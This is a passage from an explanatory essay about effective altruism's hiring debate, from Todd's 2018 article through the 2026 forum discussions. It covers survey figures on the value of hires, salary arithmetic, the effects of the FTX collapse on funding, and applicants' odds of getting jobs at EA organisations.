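Todd suggested that organisations publish their typical ratio of applicants to hires, as a commenter had suggested in October. One commenter welcomed the idea when 80,000 Hours posted the article on the EA Forum. This commenter wrote that if 1,000 people applied for 50 places a year, they would not rely too much on getting one, and that people who still lacked the right skills could build them elsewhere.

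Another commenter doubted that the ratio would be much use to applicants, and mentioned a Walmart in Washington that accepted about 2.6% of them. Business Insider's *Applicants For Jobs At The New DC Walmart Face Worse Odds* reported more than 23,000 applications for 600 jobs there, while Harvard was accepting 6.1% of its applicants. The ratio depends on who applies, so the lower rate does not make Walmart harder for a strong candidate to get into. An average would have a similar flaw. If the ten best candidates for an operations job each have 15 years of experience, it makes no difference that the median applicant has less than one.

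The commenter who had welcomed the ratios also made a better suggestion, that employers describe what set the top applicants apart and which skills were common or rare among the rest. That would give people the specific profiles Todd had asked for in his first point.

Todd repeated the October advice to test one's fit without a large commitment, and added that people should probably not leave a job hoping to get one of these roles.

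### Whether higher pay would solve it

Todd's eighth point was that raising pay, an economist's first response to a shortage of workers, does not always work. The obstacle may be a long search or years of training rather than low pay. Many candidates do not care much about money, and higher pay can attract people for the wrong reasons or damage a charity's reputation. Employers may also feel obliged to raise everyone else's pay.

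To show how expensive that last effect can be, he imagined an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10% to attract one more person. If the old salary is $60,000, the wage bill goes from $600,000 to $726,000. The increase of $126,000 equals 2.1 old salaries, slightly more than the "double" in the article. The new person receives $66,000 of it and the existing staff share the other $60,000. The cost of a hire grows with the size of the organisation, so with 50 existing staff and the same raise, the next hire would cost 6.1 old salaries.

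A hire at double the cost could still be good value if the survey figures were roughly right. The median for a junior employee was $450,000 over three years, or $150,000 a year beyond normal salary. In this example, raising pay costs $66,000 a year more than hiring at the old rate. So fairness to existing staff doesn't fully explain why employers didn't offer more. They must also have doubted that the money would attract the right person, or found that searching and training cost too much.

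The 2017 survey contains some direct evidence. 80,000 Hours asked what organisations might do if they tried to spend more on attracting people, and published 16 answers. The respondent who guessed that 50% higher salaries would boost hiring by 10% also expected total costs to rise by about 30%, though existing staff might become 5–10% more productive. Five of the 16 mentioned having to raise existing staff's salaries, or the resentment that not doing so would cause. One thought suitable people didn't really exist, and another said it was hard to train people and come to trust them. But others would have raised pay or spent more on recruitment, and one suspected that many good candidates had never heard about the jobs.

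One respondent thought higher salaries would do little because the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic. Behar disagreed, arguing that low pay also excludes people with children, debts or ageing parents, and demands the largest sacrifice from experienced people, who can earn the most elsewhere. Employers had plenty of junior applicants but were short of experienced managers and specialists, as we would expect if Behar were right. As he acknowledged, the movement's youth would produce the same pattern, so the pattern does not prove that pay was the cause.

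A commenter on the Forum then said they had often heard people base their salary expectations on starting pay at a large EA organisation, and that this hurt smaller organisations and anyone trying to run cheaply. 80,000 Hours replied that it had worried about this when setting its own salaries, and added a sentence about it to the article. Another commenter warned that if organisations tacitly colluded to hold down pay, they might find it harder to recruit and keep staff. 80,000 Hours later removed the sentence, explaining that the worry had not affected its final policy and that it did not recommend that other organisations act on it.

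Which effect matters more depends on where the extra staff would come from. Higher pay at one organisation mostly moves staff away from another if they are competing for the same few people, but all the organisations could gain if it attracts people from outside the movement. Todd advised organisations short of people for a particular role to seriously consider raising pay for it, without expecting this to solve the whole problem.

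### How long a shortage lasts

Todd's last point was that shortages can change quickly. Some posts that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier had recently drawn so many good applicants that employers could not choose between the best ones. Organisations were also building management teams, which would let them take on more staff. But someone investing in their career needs to know what will be scarce over the next 5 to 20 years, while employers often talk about the next year or so.

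The 2018 survey had asked about needs over five years to help with this. In it, 20 respondents said their own organisation needed operations staff, up from 10 in 2017, but 80,000 Hours had concluded that the movement's main needs looked stable enough to be worth preparing for. Two surveys a year apart, with fewer than 40 respondents each, cannot show whether a shortage will last for a decade.

Leaders also strongly preferred to hire sooner. The median respondent would have given up one good hire now for two equally able people in two years, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year. 80,000 Hours warned readers not to change their careers because of that figure, since some respondents had misunderstood the question. Taken literally, the figure would be a strong reason not to spend years on preparation.

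*The career and the community* favoured preparation. It offered a very uncertain guess that several years in an outside job could, in many cases, make someone more than ten times as valuable as a new graduate. If the movement will need experienced people in 15 years, whatever stops young people from gaining experience is already a bottleneck, whether that is a lack of mentors at EA organisations or a culture that discourages people from working elsewhere.

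### What Todd did not take back

Todd still believed that many of the most pressing problems were highly constrained by specific skills. People who could be a good fit for those gaps should usually make them their first priority, ahead of earning to give. For everyone else, he continued to recommend building career capital and earning to give as high-impact options. He ended with a procedure for choosing a career:

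1. List jobs that would relieve an important bottleneck in a pressing problem, including jobs outside EA organisations.
2. Work out whether any of them might be a good fit. If not, consider other problems, other bottlenecks or earning to give.
3. Run cheap tests to learn more about your fit.
4. If a job still looks promising, try it for a number of years.
5. Continue if it goes well, and otherwise try something else.
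6. Keep a good backup plan throughout, because any of these options could easily fail.

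## What changed afterwards, from 2019 to 2026

In February 2019, three months after Todd's article, an applicant writing under a pseudonym posted *After one year of applying for EA jobs* on the EA Forum. It is the best-known complaint about the movement's job market. The post appeared too late to have prompted Todd's article, but most of the year it describes came before that article. The applicant had applied for 20 positions concerned with the long-term future, building the movement or making grants. They abandoned three of the applications and received no offers. The hours they listed add up to 298, more than seven full-time weeks, and they guessed that finding and choosing the positions had taken about as long again.

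The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students, had eight peer-reviewed publications, and reached the last stage for five of the jobs. They wrote that if they had known how competitive these jobs were, they would have chosen positions more carefully and looked into other careers sooner.

Capable people can get a result like this. Someone who completes 17 independent applications has a 16% chance of at least one offer if each succeeds 1% of the time, 40% at a 3% rate, and 83% at 10%. Real applications are not independent, so the true chances are probably lower, but even on these figures most people facing a 3% rate would get no offers that year. 80,000 Hours wrote that May that acceptance rates were under 10%, sometimes well under, and that the 20 or so organisations had only about 20 to 40 openings a year between them.

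Another job seeker replied with their records for 2018. They had spent about 101 hours on specific applications, including 30 on the Future of Humanity Institute's Research Scholars Programme, which accepted them. The programme had rejected the first applicant, who spent 50 hours on their application.

Rethink Charity, which ran the movement's annual survey, found similar frustration in a much larger group in 2019. It asked what kept people from getting more involved. Of the 1,756 who answered, 29% said there were too few jobs that fit them and 23% said it was too hard to get an EA job. Also in 2019, 607 respondents had applied to an EA organisation or planned to work at one, but had never worked at one. At 20 to 40 openings a year, hiring them all would take 15 to 30 years. This estimate somewhat exaggerates the problem, since respondents decided for themselves what counted as an EA organisation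 and probably had more than 20 organisations in mind.

The same data allow a rough check on Todd's claim that the shortage was of specific skills. Rethink Charity asked people in which fields they had at least three years of work experience or graduate study. Of the 1,206 who answered, 214 named management and 131 operations, but only 76 named generalist research and 13 technical AI safety. Having only 13 people with that much experience in technical AI safety is a real shortage. A shortage of managers is harder to explain by numbers alone, though three years of management may not prepare someone to run a research institute.

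### How 80,000 Hours revised its advice

In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a note to the page reporting its 2018 survey, warning that the page "may be misleading" without Todd's clarifications. In May it added a second note, pointing to its article advising against relying on the dollar figures. It also planned automatic warnings for its old articles. It then had hundreds of pages of old content and the equivalent of one full-time person working on written material.

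Warnings like these leave the original text in place. An undergraduate new to the movement found the disclaimers in the careers guide "a little bizarre", because the student felt obliged to read each passage and then disregard it. The student was considering operations work and still could not tell how competitive the jobs were, or whether the shortage would last another five to ten years.

The undergraduate was commenting on a post by Arden Koehler (2019), *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations*. Koehler was about to join 80,000 Hours but wrote in a personal capacity. She thought Todd's article had helped less than the organisation might have hoped, partly because it came out after the confusion had spread.

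Koehler also traced the confusion to two causes. First, 80,000 Hours kept repeating that effective altruism was not all about earning to give, because many outsiders still thought it was. Regular readers had never thought so, but they heard the correction most often, and some concluded that earning to give was a bad choice for almost everyone. Second, the organisation knew most about the employers closest to it, so it featured their jobs more than equally good ones elsewhere. If she is right, one clarifying article could do little, because both causes would continue after it was published.

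Koehler advised readers to stop treating 80,000 Hours' recommendations as a single ranking of careers for everybody, and to try to do the best thing on the shorter list of careers open to them. Michael Plant, a commenter, objected that any general recommendation implies a ranking for somebody, so the organisation could not both give useful advice and deny having a list. Koehler answered that it makes sense to list careers that a particular group should consider. This is coherent, but it leaves each reader to work out whether they belong to the group.

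In its review of 2019, 80,000 Hours listed as one of its mistakes not making it clear enough that there were high-impact jobs outside EA organisations. It had noticed the problem in 2018 and written a post about it, but this was not enough. It now thought it should have written several short posts and discussed the subject on its podcast. It had since recorded some episodes, and almost all the jobs it had added to its job board were outside EA organisations.

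Another entry on 80,000 Hours' list of mistakes shows how hard it can be to follow Todd's advice to name the exact skill needed. In early 2018, leading people in AI safety told the organisation that researchers in the field should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. It later gave the figure as the top ten in its published career review, and remained unsure. Some people it had advised in 2017 were already preparing based on older recommendations. They had good alternatives, because the same training suits AI policy, engineering and earning to give.

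By late 2020 Todd wanted to drop the phrase "talent constraints". *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) discussed thinking in terms of profiles of people instead. Todd described three stages in the movement's growth. Around 2012 it mainly needed money. Then large donors arrived, and it needed able people willing to work on whatever seemed most pressing. In the third stage it needed people with particular skills, and the organisational capacity to find, train and manage new staff. He thought a recent graduate without special training might find it a little harder to get a job than in 2016.

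Todd's example was a recruitment round at Open Philanthropy. More than 100 applicants had very strong CVs and seemed committed to its mission. It gave 12 of them long trials and hired five, although it could easily have paid for more. Todd concluded that Open Philanthropy had plenty of strong applicants but too few who could start work as researchers with little training. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the round, had written that he usually could not tell who would be a good fit until about two months into the trial. This suggests that some of the people Open Philanthropy needed may have been among those it rejected without a trial.

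### Funding before and after FTX

Todd's third stage assumed that money was fairly plentiful. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (July 2021), he estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes, and warned that the figure could easily be off by $10 billion. About $22.5 billion of it belonged to Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, which give away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another $16.5 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had taken up earning to give.

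Committed funds had grown by about 37% a year since 2015. The movement had about 7,400 active members, and had recently been growing by 10–20% a year. Todd illustrated this with what he called "semi-made-up numbers". He assumed that donors could spend 2% of their capital each year without running it down, and would employ 30% of members at $100,000 each. The last column repeats his calculation without the $16.5 billion from FTX.

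| | 2015 | 2021 | 2021 without FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion | $33.5 billion |
| People | 2,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Sustainable spending per year | $200 million | $1,000 million | $670 million |
| Cost of employing 30% of people | $75 million | $225 million | $225 million |
| Surplus per year | $125 million | $775 million | $445 million |

Only a small part of the committed money was being given to charities each year. Todd's latest estimate of actual giving, from early 2020, was $420 million a year, about 1% of the total committed. FTX's founders had so far given only millions a year. They had no foundation, and could not have sold much of their stake without crashing its price. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value.

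He still concluded that the movement most needed people who could think of large projects, start and run them, or judge which ones to fund. He would typically prefer one additional suitable person in such a role to a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million. For supporting roles, such as research assistants and operations staff, his range was $400,000 to $4 million. These figures rest on one person's judgement, and they are as striking as the survey figures that 80,000 Hours told readers in 2019 not to rely on.

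This time Todd gave the odds alongside the values. He counted about 40 supporting roles advertised on the job board in two months, which suggests about 240 a year, and guessed that about 1,000 early-career members wanted such jobs. Supporting roles were limited because someone in a leadership role has to create each one. He repeated his advice to have a backup plan.

The money grew for another year. Forbes valued Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion in mid-2022, and *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* puts the peak of all money allocated to effective altruism at close to $50 billion. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Kahn (2022) reported in Fortune that billions of dollars intended for good causes had vanished.

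Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but the fall in Meta's share price had already reduced its funds, and it now faced requests from those FTX had funded. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Karnofsky (2022) announced that Open Philanthropy would fund a smaller share of proposals concerned with the long-term future. It paused most new commitments in AI safety, biosecurity and movement building for about a month while it decided how much stricter to be. Karnofsky still expected it to spend billions of dollars on these areas over the coming decades, and he expected no immediate change to its global health work.

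Readers disagreed about what Open Philanthropy should do. One argued that it should spend more for a year, because it had always been short of good projects ready for funding and could now choose from many that already had staff. James Ozden replied that FTX had approved these projects when money was easy to get, and that some no longer deserved support. He suggested three months' funding to help people move on. Some projects had gone from ample funds to almost none within days, though their staff had the same skills as before. Todd had warned in 2018 that shortages can change quickly. He was writing about the supply of applicants, but the warning applied at least as well to the supply of money.

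In 2021 Todd listed founders of new projects among the people the movement needed most. In May 2023, 80,000 Hours (2023) moved that career from its priority paths to those it considered "high-impact but especially competitive". It cited the loss of funding and the number of projects people had recently started, which made an additional one less valuable. Anyone who had followed the 2021 advice and spent those two years preparing to found a project now faced a crowded field.

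### A better survey question

80,000 Hours drafted a replacement in 2019 for the survey question that had caused so much trouble. In the new version, a genie offers an employer either to create an applicant who is as far ahead of the next best as the employer's last recruit had seemed to be, or to give a sum of money to whichever organisations the employer names. This would have measured a candidate's advantage over the runner-up and reminded leaders that money can do good at other organisations.

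In a 2024 survey, Rethink Priorities asked 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders of organisations that build and guide the effective altruism movement, to compare their first-choice hire directly with the runner-up. They imagined a typical hiring round and said how much money would make up for getting their second choice, or for leaving the post empty.

| Average compensation | Junior post | Senior post |
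|---|---|---|
| For hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| For leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

At both levels, the first choice's advantage is a little under a third of the value of filling the post. Commenters had wanted this figure in October 2018. The median value of a second-choice junior candidate was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might barely cover the cost of hiring one. That would help explain why an organisation with two good finalists so often hires only one.

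The averages are well below those of the earlier surveys, but the older question was about losing a trusted employee for three years. The new answers also varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and several respondents found the questions too difficult. A commenter on the Forum later pointed out the odd implication that an employer should be about equally happy with its first choice working two-thirds of full time or its second choice working full time. The commenter doubted that a few interviews and work tests could identify the best candidate so reliably, because repeating the process might well produce a different winner. Muehlhauser's two months of uncertainty support this doubt.

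Rethink Priorities also asked how much more money each organisation could use over the next year before its extra spending became less than half as cost-effective. The answers totalled $86.25 million, with a median of $5 million. Leaders had rated their need for money fairly low in 2018, so these organisations seem to have wanted it more after FTX collapsed. But the question encouraged high answers, and the organisers had chosen some attendees because they worked in fundraising.

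Respondents rated leadership the most valuable skill, at 6.8 out of 7, and philosophical training the least, at 3.0. On AI safety, they agreed most strongly that the field should include many more people from outside effective altruism. This differs from Todd's 2015 argument that funders would have to begin with the few people who shared their values.

### The same puzzle in 2025 and 2026

For applicants, little seemed to have improved. *Thank You For Your Time*, a July 2024 study of job seekers in the movement, concluded that the core problem was too many people competing for too few "high impact" jobs. A year later, Siobhan Ball (2025), in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, reported applying for about 25 roles since January. Most had drawn 300 to 400 applicants, and one had drawn more than 1,200.

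Applicant numbers are poor evidence of competition because many applications are automated or careless, as one person explained in reply to Ball. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff said she had run five hiring rounds with 91 to 137 applicants each. She added that the job board listed 715 vacancies, so the movement's five to ten thousand members could not be sending hundreds of applications to every one. Ball answered that the applicants need not belong to the movement, since years of advertising for impactful careers had attracted many other people.

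The best evidence of a continuing shortage came from someone at Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal protection. It had advertised 3,000 jobs from 2021 to 2024 and classed about 380 of them as high-impact. Employers had to advertise 18% of those again, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The classification partly depended on whether a job needed scarce skills, which explains some of the difference. Employers advertised more than four in five of the high-impact jobs only once, although these were supposed to be hard to fill.

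Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, told Ball that even if the movement had enough talent, the problems it works on still needed more. In February 2026, Nick asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* how more people could be needed when candidates with elite credentials could not find work, and why organisations with plenty of money did not create more jobs.

Barnes gave two reasons, both familiar from 2018: that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the particular skills or background knowledge a role needs, and that organisations lack the management capacity to take on more people.

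Nick accepted both points as descriptions of hiring but thought the message still misled applicants. An employer with 300 good candidates can insist on someone who needs no training, which looks like a surplus of candidates to the other 299. When technology companies urgently needed staff during the pandemic, they hired quickly and trained people who did not quite fit. Nick also asked why funders did not pay for more managers and better training if management was the obstacle. The comparison is imperfect because a charity with ten staff cannot survive as many hiring mistakes as a large technology company. The question about managers is harder to dismiss, especially because leaders had been asking for managers since at least 2018.

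In one reply, Alex Parry suggested that organisations had made this shortage worse by giving too much weight to experience inside the movement. He thought someone with a couple of years at an EA organisation could beat a candidate who had held much more responsibility elsewhere. He based this on conversations with mid-career professionals, and some readers disagreed.

Others discussed whether training would help. Ula Zarosa, who has worked at several EA charities, thought experienced people had too few ways to learn what these employers look for. Henry Stanley replied that MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, and BlueDot, which runs courses, should already be producing plenty of useful recruits for AI safety. Zarosa suspected that such programmes mainly suited extremely skilled people who could win a place. Neither offered figures on how many participants found jobs.

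Several people wanted 80,000 Hours to change what it told the public. One compared it to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. Even if the advertisement describes the food accurately, the customers who miss out will not come back, and the restaurant could have said how many portions it had. Zarosa doubted there was a good way to describe the odds without deterring the rare people the charities needed. A parent of small children, trying to change careers with little time to spare, still wanted to know the odds, and wrote that there was no point in applying if organisations could fill their posts with recent graduates of elite colleges.
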